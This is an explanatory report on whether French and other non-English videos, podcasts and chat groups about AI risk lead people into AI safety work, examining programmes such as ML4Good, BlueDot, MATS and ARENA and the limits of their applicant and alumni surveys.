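# Do non-English media on AI risk bring people into AI safety research?

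## What does it mean for a video, podcast or chat group to recruit a safety researcher?

National-language media on AI risk are videos, podcasts, newsletters and chat groups that discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence in a language other than English, for a national or regional audience. Examples include a YouTube interview in French about losing control of AI systems and a Discord server where students in Paris discuss the same subject. Nearly everyone who watches or joins will stay in their existing career, but a few may end up working on AI safety, and the organisations that train newcomers want to know where those few come from. Carolina Oliveira, then at the training organisation ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that finding motivated people outside the field's existing circles was a "huge pain point".

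AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which is roughly how most people in the field describe it, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. A researcher might, for example, design tests that still work when a model can detect them, or look for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that anyone can download.

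People usually enter this work through short training programmes. University courses are scarce. Around the end of 2024, CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, described its own course as the only accredited one in France on the safety of general-purpose AI. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) concludes that fellowships "seem to be the default way" in for researchers, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Fellowships give newcomers a working knowledge of the field, contacts, and some proof of motivation to show an employer. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, by Żurek's count, so people tend to start with a course or camp that is easier to get into.

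### The programmes and the forums

Many people start with BlueDot Impact's free online courses. The introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, in discussion groups of about eight. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) The course accepts both newcomers and experienced people from policy, security or engineering. BlueDot also runs *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course for people with a technical background, which it presents as preparation for the more competitive programmes.

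ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for about 20 people, with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a good deal of reading (ML4Good, 2026). The bootcamp began in France in 2022. Oliveira told Gaspar that its founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and found that a bootcamp persuaded more people to work on AI safety full-time than any of these did for the same money.

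ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is more technical. It lasts four to five weeks in London and takes around 30 people. Participants need to code well in Python and know some of the mathematics behind modern AI (ARENA, 2026). MATS is a 12-week research fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London, in which each fellow works on a project with an established researcher. It pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and welcomes technical researchers without machine-learning experience if they show strong reasoning (MATS, 2026). It is also much larger than the bootcamps, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026 (MATS, *Summer 2026*).

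AI Safety Camp is a three-month online programme in which teams work on projects chosen beforehand. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen stresses that it is useful to newcomers far from the field's hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One of the projects that AI Safety Camp (2025) listed for early 2026 was a new YouTube channel about AI risk. Programmes of this kind therefore train communicators, organisers and policy staff as well as researchers, and someone recruited by a video may never do research.

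Most of this happens in English. ML4Good teaches all its camps in English, even those in France. A French speaker who first learns about AI risk in French will eventually have to read, apply and study in English, and will then come across the English forums.

Those forums are three websites. LessWrong is a discussion site that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum, closely tied to LessWrong, carries more technical posts on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The forums' standing is linked to the field's history. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence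 on the field's later direction.

AI safety programs also advertise on the forums. ML4Good posted its summer 2026 call for applicants on LessWrong, AI Safety Camp has advertised for project leads on the Alignment Forum, and MATS posted its latest call on the EA Forum. Someone who "came through LessWrong" may have spent years reading arguments there or just followed a link to an application form.

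### From a first video to a first job

*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes four steps into the field: discovering the subject, starting to care about it, building skills and choosing a job. When judging media, it helps to distinguish two more steps, meeting other people and applying, because a video and a chat group influence people at different steps.

1. Hearing of the subject. The place where this happens is the person's first source: a video, a novel, a lecturer's aside.
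2. Taking it seriously, which may come years afterwards.
3. Meeting others who share the concern, in a local group, at a conference or on a chat server.
4. Applying to a programme. Whatever led the person to that particular application is the last prompt. It might be a job board, an advert or a message from a friend.
5. Training.
6. A first role, in research or in one of the jobs around it.

The conversion rate between one stage and the next is the share of people at the earlier stage who reach the later one. The overview puts YouTube, podcasts and the forums at the start, where people first learn about AI risk, and lists the forums again among the things that make people care. It also describes people dropping out at the start, because many become interested through a video or podcast that never tells them where to learn more or whom to ask. This is an organiser's judgement, based partly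 on conversations with people who have run or completed programmes, and the overview gives no figure for how many people drop out at that point.

People skip stages and return to earlier ones. One reader who commented on the overview had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years. That changed when a hiring round for grantmakers appeared on LinkedIn. The reader contacted a college classmate who worked at the organisation, applied, and was rejected. The reader went through the links the classmate had sent only after the rejection, and eventually completed a BlueDot course. The job application therefore came before the training and most of the interest. The reader saw "very little chance" of having gone further without the classmate's follow-up, so an account that named only LinkedIn would leave out the person who mattered most.

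### One entrant, three answers

Consider an invented entrant, Camille, who studies computer science in Lyon.

In 2024 Camille watches a French YouTube video about AI risk. It unsettles her, but within a week she has stopped thinking about it. A year later a friend adds her to a French-language Discord group on the subject. She joins its discussions, reads what members recommend and takes a BlueDot course, and one regular keeps telling her she would be good at this work. In spring 2026, while looking for something to do over the summer, she finds an ML4Good bootcamp on the English-language job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and applies the same evening.

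Camille is hypothetical, but her setting is real. CeSIA reported that it had advised, worked with or given interviews to nine French YouTubers, and that one of the resulting videos had passed three million views in a month. It also reported holding about one small event a week, in Paris or on its Discord server. Three different surveys could now reach someone like her.

| Who asks | Question | Camille's answer |
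|---|---|---|
| A survey of people interested in AI safety | Where did you first hear about AI risk? | A French YouTube video |
| A questionnaire for former participants | What did most to persuade you to work on this? | The Discord group |
| The bootcamp's application form | How did you find out about the programme? | The 80,000 Hours job board |

Each answer is true, because the video was Camille's first source, the group encouraged her, and the job board was her last prompt. It is a mistake to treat any one answer as a measure of all three. The question on the application form is close to one that ML4Good asks its 2026 applicants, "How did you find out about ML4Good?", with a dozen options. That question is useful for deciding where to advertise the next bootcamp, but Camille's answer to it would leave out everything in French that led her there.

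In *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*, a project manager from India who lives in Germany recalls learning about AI safety mostly from books, articles and podcasts, though these were not national-language media. This person first encountered AI governance as a career in the 80,000 Hours book, and later found the bootcamp on the 80,000 Hours job board. If a form recorded only the job board as this person's source, the figures would leave out the podcasts.

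YouTube could therefore have a small share of the answers on application forms and still be where a large share of applicants first came across the subject. But even if half of all entrants first came across it in a video, the video could have done little to lead them to apply.

### Four claims about media and recruitment

People who say that a channel "brings people into AI safety" may mean that it reaches many people, that entrants to the field have seen it, that entrants credit it, or that entrants would not have joined without it. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it proved another.

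Audience figures, such as views, listeners, hours watched or group members, are enough to show reach. CeSIA's three million views are one example. But they are almost no evidence of entry into the field, because entry is so rare. An ML4Good round typically draws 130 to 150 applications, according to Oliveira, and 150 applications would be one for every 20,000 of those views. A video's view count would look the same whether it had supplied all of the applicants or none of them.

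Finding out whether entrants have seen the media requires asking them, preferably about specific channels, since the answer "YouTube" could mean French or English videos. CeSIA estimated that its most-watched video had reached almost a tenth of French YouTube users. If that is right, and if entrants watch YouTube much as other people do, roughly one French entrant in ten would have seen the video even if it had never influenced anybody. The share of entrants who saw it would have to be well above the share among similar people who did not enter, such as students on the same degree courses, to suggest that it had an influence. People already interested in AI risk also look for videos about it, so even an accurate report of having watched one doesn't show that it caused their interest.

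Whether entrants credit the media with influencing them depends heavily on how the question is worded. The same people would credit different sources if asked "Where did you first hear?" rather than "What led you to apply?", as with Camille. The results also depend on how many answers each person could give and how many people replied. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that only two published a response rate for the survey behind their claims about results. Without a response rate, a reader cannot tell whether a percentage describes a whole cohort or its most enthusiastic members. Even a complete survey would record what people remember, and a striking video is probably easier to remember than a forwarded link.

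Testing the claim that entrants would not have come otherwise requires knowing what they would have done had the video, group or programme not existed (the counterfactual). Entrants' own guesses are weak evidence of this. Better evidence would compare them with similar people whom the media did not reach, but none of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison group even for its own effects. A video may also bring someone into the field sooner rather than be the only reason they enter. If Camille had missed her video, she might have met the subject through another one six months later, and the first video would then have gained the field six months of her time. Ryan Kidd of MATS defended that kind of gain in a comment on the audit, arguing that the fellowship exists mainly to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible and does not need to be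 the only reason they get there.

Thomas-Walters adds that a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not have arrived anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. This condition applies to media as much as to training. ML4Good has about 20 places per bootcamp and several times as many applicants, so the bootcamp would have been full without Camille. If she took the place of someone just as capable who then gave up on the field, the French video changed who became a safety researcher but did not increase the total number.

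## Which non-English media discuss AI risk, and what do they ask their audiences to do?

French media are the best documented, mainly because CeSIA and one French creator have described their work in public requests for funding. Applicants have to explain what a video is for, so they usually say what they ask their audience to do next. But they also tend to stress what they think donors want to hear, and they know their own intentions much better than the effects of their work.

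### The Ego video

CeSIA's figure of three million views is for a video made by a French YouTuber called Ego, not by CeSIA. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money, CeSIA reports spending about 20 hours as a scientific adviser, checking facts, refining arguments and suggesting angles. It also stepped in when it thought the message was becoming gloomy enough to paralyse viewers. The video had passed four million views by the time of the proposal. Chana Messinger (2025), in *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?*, a list of people who make such videos, quotes a reader who put the figure at nearly five million.

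Viewers seem to have liked the video. Oliveira of ML4Good commented under the proposal that the video had more than 300,000 likes, about 7.6% of views, compared with an average of roughly 3.4% for MrBeast, one of the biggest YouTubers. Another commenter gave a university talk on AI safety and found that many of the students had already seen the video.

CeSIA's first attempt at advising a YouTuber reached far fewer people. It spent about ten hours advising IA Mania, whose earlier videos had been more in favour of speeding up AI, and the resulting video got 25,000 views. Ego's video got about 4 million views after about 20 hours of advice. CeSIA lists its luck with Ego among the project's risks because it cannot promise donors another video that popular.

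CeSIA wanted these videos to influence politics. It argues in the proposal that researchers have already produced plenty of knowledge about AI's risks, and that the difficulty is getting this knowledge to the public, whose support is needed for good policy. It planned to track the project by counting collaborations, analysing comments and looking for mentions in other media, but did not propose to count viewers who later took a course or applied to a bootcamp. The knock-on effects it reported were also about publicity. TF1, France's main television channel, asked for an internal presentation, and a TV documentary production agency got in touch.

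CeSIA is unusually well placed to turn viewers into applicants, because it created ML4Good and teaches AI safety at two leading French universities. But in its introductory post on LessWrong, CeSIA listed its work with YouTubers under "public outreach" and its bootcamps, university teaching and Discord events under "academic field-building". Its field-building also includes recordings of its university course, published on YouTube in French. These are for people who have already decided to study AI safety, whereas Ego's video could reach people who had never thought about the subject.

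According to CeSIA, the YouTubers it advised have consistently mentioned it in their video descriptions, so a curious viewer could look it up and find its bootcamps and Discord events. CeSIA discusses these mentions as a matter of transparency, because advertising standards in many countries require creators to disclose substantial outside help. The mentions are a weak invitation, though, and most viewers probably never open the description.

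### The Flares and other French channels

The Flares, a YouTube channel and podcast about the future of humanity, is a much smaller operation than Ego's, but AI risk is now its main subject. Its co-founder Gaetan Selle, a filmmaker, does nearly all the work on the videos. By spring 2026, The Flares had almost 80,000 subscribers and about eight million views.

*The Flares* took around eight years to collect its eight million views, and it turned to AI safety only recently. Its episodes from April and May 2025, as listed on PodcastAI, include one on superintelligence and life after scarcity, but also cover cultured meat, cryonics and brain preservation. The eight million views therefore overstate how much of its audience came for AI risk. A better guide is the view count of a recent video about a well-known graph from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete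 on their own, which had reached about 104,000.

Selle is unusually clear about what the channel asks viewers to do. It sends viewers who are worried about AI to the website of Pause IA, the French counterpart of a movement that campaigns for a pause in AI development, which has tools for contacting their elected officials. Selle calls this "one of my main calls to action", so there may be others. The funding request describes the channel as a "field-building and public-understanding project", but its stated long-term goal is a better-informed French-speaking public. The request doesn't mention courses, bootcamps or jobs.

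Sending people to Pause IA could still bring a few of them into AI safety research, because someone who joins a campaign meets others who share the concern, and one of them may know about a bootcamp. But a person can also write to a member of parliament in ten minutes without meeting anyone, and then feel they have done enough.

Writing to a politician also suits a large audience better than applying to a bootcamp. If one in a thousand viewers of the METR video had applied to ML4Good, the bootcamp would have received about 100 applications, most of the number it gets in a normal round, and would have had room for few of those applicants. A creator who wanted to recruit would do better to recommend an introductory course such as BlueDot's.

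Shaïman Thürler's channel, Le Futurologue, has closer personal links to the people who run training. CeSIA names Thürler among its collaborators. One podcast guest was an AI safety researcher who sat on the board of EffiSciences, a French organisation that promotes research on major world problems. The same guest co-founded the European Network for AI Safety, which connects researchers and organisers in Europe with opportunities near them, so a listener who looked up the guest could quickly find an opening. Another episode covered the actions and demands of Pause IA, so Thürler's audience has heard from campaigners as well as researchers.

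The episode notes on MyPodcastData's *Le Futurologue* page consist mostly of guest biographies and timestamps, with no links to courses or job boards. But podcast directories often cut or reformat notes, so Thürler may include such links elsewhere. Someone could settle the question for all these channels in a day or two by counting the links to training in their YouTube video descriptions.

Science4All is larger, with 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views, but its creator, the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang, is mainly concerned with a different danger, the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see online. Waag's *Science4All* entry describes videos on YouTube's algorithm and the manipulation of information, and sums up their central idea as the harm done by optimising for engagement. Hoang also co-founded Tournesol, a participatory research project on democratic recommendation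 algorithms, as well as a company that offers training and advice on the security of machine-learning systems. A viewer who wanted to act on these videos might therefore join Tournesol rather than ML4Good or MATS.

Monsieur Phi, Thibaut Giraud's philosophy channel, is the other French channel with a documented link to the wider community. Several people in an effective altruism survey first heard of the movement from it or from Science4All. It is unclear what Giraud and Hoang ask viewers to do about AI risk, but the survey answers show that people can discover a movement through a channel regardless of what its creator asks of them.

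Two more science channels have links to AI safety. CeSIA gave an interview to La Tronche en Biais, a popular sceptics' channel that has expressed interest in covering AI safety again. David Louapre, who runs and presents Science Étonnante, announced a move into AI safety research at Hugging Face, according to the reader Messinger quotes.

Parlons Futur, a podcast, is one of the smaller outlets. In its 12-minute episode *IA : "un risque existentiel non négligeable"* (June 2025), the host lists leading researchers and company heads who have called the danger real. The episode could lead someone who has only heard of AI risk to take it seriously, but it gives no guidance on what to do next.

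Jérémy Perret's project is the closest French example of media made for people who might enter AI safety. Hear This Idea's *Amplify grantees* describes a small grant to Perret for audio, text and visual content that would help French speakers "navigate the field of AI safety" and speed up field-building in France. On an EA Forum profile, Perret says one reason to make more French content is to lower the language barrier. Such content would help someone who already cares about AI risk but struggles with technical English more than another introduction to the dangers would.

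French speakers can also talk to each other on Sécurité de l'IA, a French-language Discord server open to anyone interested in making AI safe. AISafety.com, a website for people who want to enter the field, lists the server in its *Communities* directory and rates it "very active". Unlike a video, a server like this lets someone ask whether a bootcamp is worth applying for and get an answer from a person who has attended it.

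### Other languages

Outside French, groups are easier to find than channels. AISafety.com's *Media channels* page recommends dozens of videos, podcasts, newsletters and books, and describes none of them as being in a language other than English. The non-English section of Messinger's list is entirely French, and Messinger copied it from a reader's comment. Since the list lacked several French channels with large audiences until that reader wrote in, it could easily also lack channels in languages whose speakers seldom read the EA Forum.

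Neither list includes a channel or podcast on AI risk in German, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Arabic or Korean. This is weak evidence that none exist, and a reason to search in those languages.

The directory of groups rates how active each group is but does not give membership figures. It identifies some French, Spanish and Russian groups by language, but most others only by city, university or country. A group in Berlin or Tokyo may well meet in English.

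**Russian.** Russian speakers may have the most complete route into the field in their own language. Start in AI Safety, a very active Telegram group, shares courses, fellowships, events and grants, and other Russian Telegram groups organise projects or discuss AI risk. Monoid AI Safety Hub teaches in Russian and has a physical space in Moscow. In its *Announcement*, the hub offered 100 to 150 free places on its seventh course, on testing AI systems. The course was scheduled for March to June 2026, online or in person, with five weeks of study and five weeks on a project with a mentor. The Russian-speaking EA community also has a Telegram channel, a Discord server and a translation of the 80,000 Hours career guide.

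These groups have ties to the English forums. One meets to read Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, and another is for readers of his Harry Potter novel. Monoid advertised its Russian-language course in English and asked readers to forward the announcement to anyone who spoke Russian. Someone who entered AI safety research after years in Russian-language chats could therefore have got most of their ideas about it from Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong.

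**Spanish.** Laura González Salmerón and Pablo Stafforini host La bisagra de la historia ("the hinge of history"), with occasional help from Pablo Melchor. They interview Spanish-speaking experts about major world problems, including AI, and one episode covers trends in AI models. At launch, they asked listeners for feedback and guest suggestions but did not mention training. Spanish-speaking AI safety groups come closer to recruiting people. IA Safety offers education and monthly meetups for Spanish speakers around the world. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has a Telegram chat, offers courses and helps students enter the field. AI Safety Colombia, which uses WhatsApp, also trains people.

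**Portuguese.** AI Safety Brazil runs monthly meetups and study groups, and impactRIO, at a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, runs fellowships based on BlueDot's courses. CeSIA reported that people at an ML4Good bootcamp in Brazil in July 2024 created or revived groups there and in Argentina and Colombia. If members of those groups now apply to bootcamps, that is partly a result of the earlier bootcamp.

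**German.** Germany has a national organisation, Safe AI Germany, and local groups in cities including Berlin, Frankfurt and Tübingen. Safe AI Germany uses Slack, and some local groups have Telegram or WhatsApp chats. They mainly hold talks, run reading groups and do research. The Berlin group, aisafety.berlin, has offered to help the 80,000 Hours channel AI in Context make a German version, though it suggested that Spanish, Hindi and perhaps Mandarin were more important. It noted that the German and Spanish versions of the science channel Kurzgesagt each have about two million subscribers. Kurzgesagt covers many subjects, so those figures show the potential audience for translated science videos, not the level of interest in AI risk.

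**Japanese.** AI Safety Tokyo holds a monthly study group on the research literature, which suits people who are already fairly committed. The AI Alignment Network uses its members' contacts in universities and industry to strengthen alignment research in Japan and nearby. AISafety.com lists both as local groups and shows no public chat for either.

**Chinese.** The Open Community for AI Safety China helps people study the subject and shares information about it on Chinese social networks. It is one of the few groups in the directory that explicitly combine media with learning. Students and alumni at National Taiwan University run a reading group and intensive workshops based on ARENA's material. The newsletters about China on AISafety.com's media page are for readers outside the country. ChinAI translates Chinese writing into English, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports on developments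 there.

**Hindi and Korean.** Hear This Idea also funded Varun Agrawal to start an interview podcast in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, about planning a career around doing good. It was for an Indian audience and not specifically about AI. The founder of EO, a media company with more than a million subscribers and a following in Korea, planned to interview AI safety researchers during the autumn 2026 round of the Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme for creators. The fellowship's *Meet the Fellows* announcement does not give the language of the interviews.

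Groups in several other countries offer ways to get into AI safety but have no obvious channel or podcast. AI Safety Poland runs courses and project groups and has a Facebook group. In Vietnam, AnToàn.AI and the Hanoi AI Safety Network use Discord, and the Hanoi group runs introductory fellowships. AI Safety Hungary offers courses and individual mentoring. For somebody in Warsaw or Hanoi, the first local contact with AI safety may therefore be a student club, with most of the videos and reading in English.

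### Persuasion, recruitment and money

Most of the French videos are meant to influence public opinion, while most of the groups that mention courses or fellowships want to reach people who might work on AI safety. Some media do both, and a person can enter the field after watching a video made for voters. But success should be judged by each outlet's purpose. The Flares succeeds if Selle's viewers write to their representatives, even if none of them applies to a bootcamp, whereas Start in AI Safety would fail if its members read about fellowships but never applied.

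Most of the money for video comes from organisations that want to reach the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, pays creators to raise awareness through its *Digital Media Accelerator*. In September 2026 it gave priority to videos about loss of control, harm from advanced systems, and companies racing to replace people. Its examples of what it might fund range from TikTok news to newsletters on safety research, but none is about careers or training.

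The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes this as a change of strategy. For a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which created a supply of people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Now some groups are trying to convince the wider public. The British campaign group ControlAI got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single paid collaboration with a YouTuber. Those results give it good reason to pay to reach an existing audience, as CeSIA had concluded in France.

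Organisations can also hire creators to recruit. Of the 14 people in the Frame Fellowship's autumn 2026 round, one was to work with MATS on content to attract more talented applicants, and another was to publicise Apart Research's hackathons, which are short research events. Most of the others planned to explain AI to the public. The fellow working with MATS is the clearest example of a content creator whose job is to find future researchers, but MATS is an English-speaking programme.

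Very little of the money goes to media in languages other than English. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Selle's grant was $6,000 for six months from January 2026. That is $1,000 a month, or 1% of the institute's planned monthly spending, and it paid for about one day of work a week. Crowdfunding and YouTube advertising brought in about $500 more over the year.

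Even a little support seems to have helped Selle produce more. In 2025, working part-time, Selle made one video essay and around ten podcast episodes. In the first months of 2026, with the grant and two months at the Frame Fellowship, Selle made five video essays and five podcast episodes, and the channel gained nearly 2,000 subscribers. Selle then asked for $60,000 to work on The Flares full-time for a year, and expected to return to a much more limited schedule without it.

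Other funding has been just as irregular. Hear This Idea planned to use money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, for Amplify, the programme that paid for La bisagra de la historia and Perret's French content. The exchange collapsed, and Hear This Idea had to find another donor. CeSIA asked for $18,000 to $36,000 to pay one person to advise YouTubers for three to six months. In the comments on the application, Anton Makiievskyi offered to fund the work if CeSIA would reopen it.

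## What do training programmes' own surveys say about how applicants found them?

ML4Good and BlueDot Impact both ask applicants how they heard about the programme, but training programmes publish far more about what people do after a course than about what led them to it. BlueDot has explained how it works out where applications come from, and MATS once commented on the effect of a mention on YouTube. Neither gave a figure for non-English media. The lack of figures isn't evidence that French or Spanish videos fail to bring people in, since a programme could have a hundred applicants who began with such a video and never count them.

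### What ML4Good's forms record

ML4Good asks applicants how they found it. Its spring 2026 form, which closed in February, offered eight answers and a box marked "Other (please specify)". Its summer form, which closed in July, offered twelve answers and the same box. A longer list should give more precise answers, but it makes the two rounds harder to compare. For example, if the spring form had one option for social media and the summer form split it into three, each of the three would look minor beside the old total even if just as many applicants had come through social media.

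It is unclear whether the form lists YouTube or podcasts as options. If it doesn't, applicants who found the programme that way have to type it in under "Other", and many will pick the nearest listed option instead. If YouTube is listed, the form would still need to ask which channel.

Both forms ask which country the applicant is based in, so ML4Good could compare the answers of applicants in France, where Ego's video reached millions, with those of applicants in Germany, where no video on AI risk is known to have had a similar audience. But country is a poor substitute for language. A table by country would count the project manager from India in *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May* under Germany, though nothing in the account suggests that German media played any part.

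The options can also overlap. In its call for summer applicants, ML4Good asked readers to refer good candidates and to post a short advert in Slack or Discord channels. If an applicant saw a friend post that advert on Sécurité de l'IA, the French Discord server, they could truthfully answer "a friend", "Discord" or "ML4Good's advert". Only "Discord" would lead anyone to think of French-language media.

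ML4Good teaches in English, so a Spanish speaker who became worried about AI through a podcast but didn't feel able to take a course in English would probably never apply. Application data only cover people comfortable enough in English to apply, who are also the most likely to have used English sources. The data may therefore understate how much interest national-language media create, though they could still accurately show how many applicants those media supply.

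### How BlueDot traces an application

BlueDot Impact advertised its June 2024 AI alignment course on LinkedIn, Twitter, Reddit and two smaller sites for technology workers, Blind and DEV. It developed its method to compare these adverts, combining two records of each application.

The first record came from the links in the adverts. BlueDot added UTM parameters to them, which are labels at the end of a web address that identify where the link appeared. BlueDot's website could then connect an application to the advert the applicant had clicked. The second record was the applicant's own answer to a question on the application form about where they had heard about the course.

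An applicant's link and their written answer about how they found the course often disagree, or are each partly right. In BlueDot's example, the link shows that an applicant came from LinkedIn, but the applicant writes that they heard about the course from a friend and then clicked a LinkedIn advert. BlueDot would count that as 0.7 of an applicant gained through LinkedIn. It adds up these weights to get the total for each platform.

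Suppose ten people apply through labelled LinkedIn links, and four of them also mention a friend. If those four count as 0.7 of an applicant each and the other six count in full, LinkedIn's total is 6 + (4 × 0.7) = 8.8 applicants. With a weight of 0.5, it would be 8. The weight is a judgement about how much the advert mattered, and BlueDot Impact acknowledges that it has to make such assumptions. It has tested some of them, including what people mean when they write only "LinkedIn", which could refer to an advert or to a post by someone they know. "YouTube" would need the same testing, since it could mean a paid advert, a mention in an interview, or years of watching a channel.

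The labels record clicks that people forget or don't report. They miss anyone who sees an advert, remembers the name and applies later through another link. They also overcount when somebody shares a labelled link, because everyone who uses it appears to have come from the original advert. Asking applicants directly corrects some of these errors, but BlueDot found that the answers could be vague.

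These errors would probably be worse for videos and podcasts than for adverts. Someone who hears about a course on a podcast while walking to work has nothing to click, and will search for it later. A YouTube creator can put a labelled link in the video description, but someone who watches on a television may apply the next day on a laptop without using that link. If a French creator copied the link from a LinkedIn advert into a description, BlueDot's website would record viewers who clicked it as coming from LinkedIn, and only their answers on the form could reveal the mistake.

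The platforms' own statistics were unreliable. BlueDot Impact found that Twitter's system for counting applications didn't work at all, and that Reddit's count was much lower than BlueDot's own, perhaps because many Reddit users block tracking. LinkedIn did not count applications from users in the European Economic Area, which includes France, Germany and Spain, and its documentation didn't mention this. A programme that relied on LinkedIn's figures could therefore conclude that its advert had attracted nobody from France, even if many people there had applied.

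BlueDot's results are of little help in judging national-language media, because it aimed the adverts mainly at experienced technology workers in rich English-speaking countries, and none of the five platforms it used was a video site. People already working on AI safety told BlueDot that they had seen the Twitter and Reddit adverts, which clearly had not brought them into the field. Researchers who have seen a French video could likewise have entered the field for other reasons.

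BlueDot also accepted a larger proportion of applicants from LinkedIn than from other sources, and especially wanted more of them. It suggested that LinkedIn users might be more serious about their careers, or that LinkedIn's adverts were better targeted. A source's share of applicants can therefore differ from its share of participants. A popular channel might supply a fifth of a bootcamp's applicants but a tenth of its participants, so a programme that publishes only one of these figures leaves out important information.

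### A YouTube mention for MATS

MATS publicised its summer 2023 programme on Twitter and through a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety in English. It expected the wider publicity to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but reported that it had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources.

This is the most direct published remark on whether a video brings applicants to a training programme, and it is weak evidence that a mention on a popular channel doesn't produce an influx of applications. MATS was still accepting applications when it wrote this, and it promised updated applicant statistics after the deadline. It also gave no number, and a fellowship as selective as MATS doesn't need an influx. Five strong applicants from Miles's audience would have been a good result for a single mention, and would be consistent with the remark.

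A mention of this kind mainly tests whether YouTube gives people the final prompt to apply. Some of Miles's regular viewers may have become interested in AI safety through his earlier videos and then heard about MATS on LessWrong or from a student group. Those viewers would not have been part of any influx from YouTube. MATS was also advertising more to student groups that year.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the programme received 1,296 completed applications for its ninth round and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026, an increase of about 70%. The analysis breaks applicants down by education and student status, but not by where they had heard of MATS. Better advertising, greater public interest in AI and the new centralised way of reviewing applications could each explain part of the increase. If MATS had asked applicants in both rounds the same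 question about where they had heard of it, it could show which sources had grown.

### What alumni surveys ask instead

Programmes that survey former participants tend to ask what the programme did for them. In 2024, MATS surveyed its alumni about their work since the fellowship, and 72 (46%) replied. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni, from cohorts going back to the first, answered another MATS survey. MATS warns that this survey was voluntary and that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond.

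The 2025 survey shows how a list of options can shape a result. Asked how MATS had helped them, alumni mentioned greater research or technical skill 32 times, more than any other benefit. But MATS concludes that contacts and credentials mattered more. The survey split those benefits among several options: a stronger résumé (30 mentions), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). These total 75 mentions, although one person may account for several. Similarly, if a question about sources had one option for YouTube and separate ones for the 80,000 Hours podcast, website and job board, YouTube might come top even though more people had come through 80,000 Hours.

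In 2026, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. Jack S, its programme director, said that Thomas-Walters's audit had "nudged" the organisation to release it. In the assessment, ML4Good gives the response rate for its alumni survey and tries to account for people who didn't reply. According to Charbel Raphael, who co-founded ML4Good, the assessment covers 340 alumni, about 186 of whom now work in AI safety, and participants estimate that about half of this work would not be happening without ML4Good. These figures concern what happened after the bootcamp, and it is unclear whether ML4Good also asked alumni in the survey what had first interested them in AI risk.

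According to Charbel Raphael, ML4Good alumni have founded at least 12 communities, including the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, which has grown to more than 350 members since July 2024. When applicants name one of these groups as how they found a programme, the earlier ML4Good bootcamps deserve part of the credit.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 graduates of the course were working more or less full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 participants at the start. BlueDot estimated that 20 of them would not have been doing so without the course. It compared answers to a 2024 survey with the career plans people had described in 2022, so it did not have to rely entirely on memory. A programme could use the same method to study how people find the field, by asking applicants what first interested them, keeping the answers, and checking two years later which of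 them had found work in AI safety.

ARENA surveyed all 27 participants in its sixth course, in September 2025, about the teaching, their skills and what they had gained, but its report on the course contains no figures on how they, or the roughly 280 applicants, had heard of it. According to the report, ARENA advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board, in Slack channels used by people in AI safety, and through its own mailing list. It chose these "relatively narrow channels" to reach people who already knew something about AI safety.

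If ARENA did ask its applicants how they heard about the course, most would therefore name one of those three, because ARENA had told few other people about it. Its participants came from countries including Bulgaria, Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea, and any of them might first have learned about AI risk in their own language. ARENA's advertising would have reached them only after they had found the field.

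AI Safety Camp is the only programme covered in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessment's main aim was to estimate how many participants became researchers. According to the assessment, the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, which makes it more useful to know where their interest came from.

### Small surveys in Germany

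AIS Collab Germany, an introductory course taught mostly in online discussion groups, comes closer to asking whether people would have found AI safety anyway. In its winter 2023 round, about half of those who gave feedback indicated that they would not have engaged with AI safety content or programmes without the course. In summer 2024, about a quarter said they would not otherwise have taken part in AI safety initiatives. The report's summary combines these results into a finding that 25–50% of participants "would not have engaged with AI Safety otherwise".

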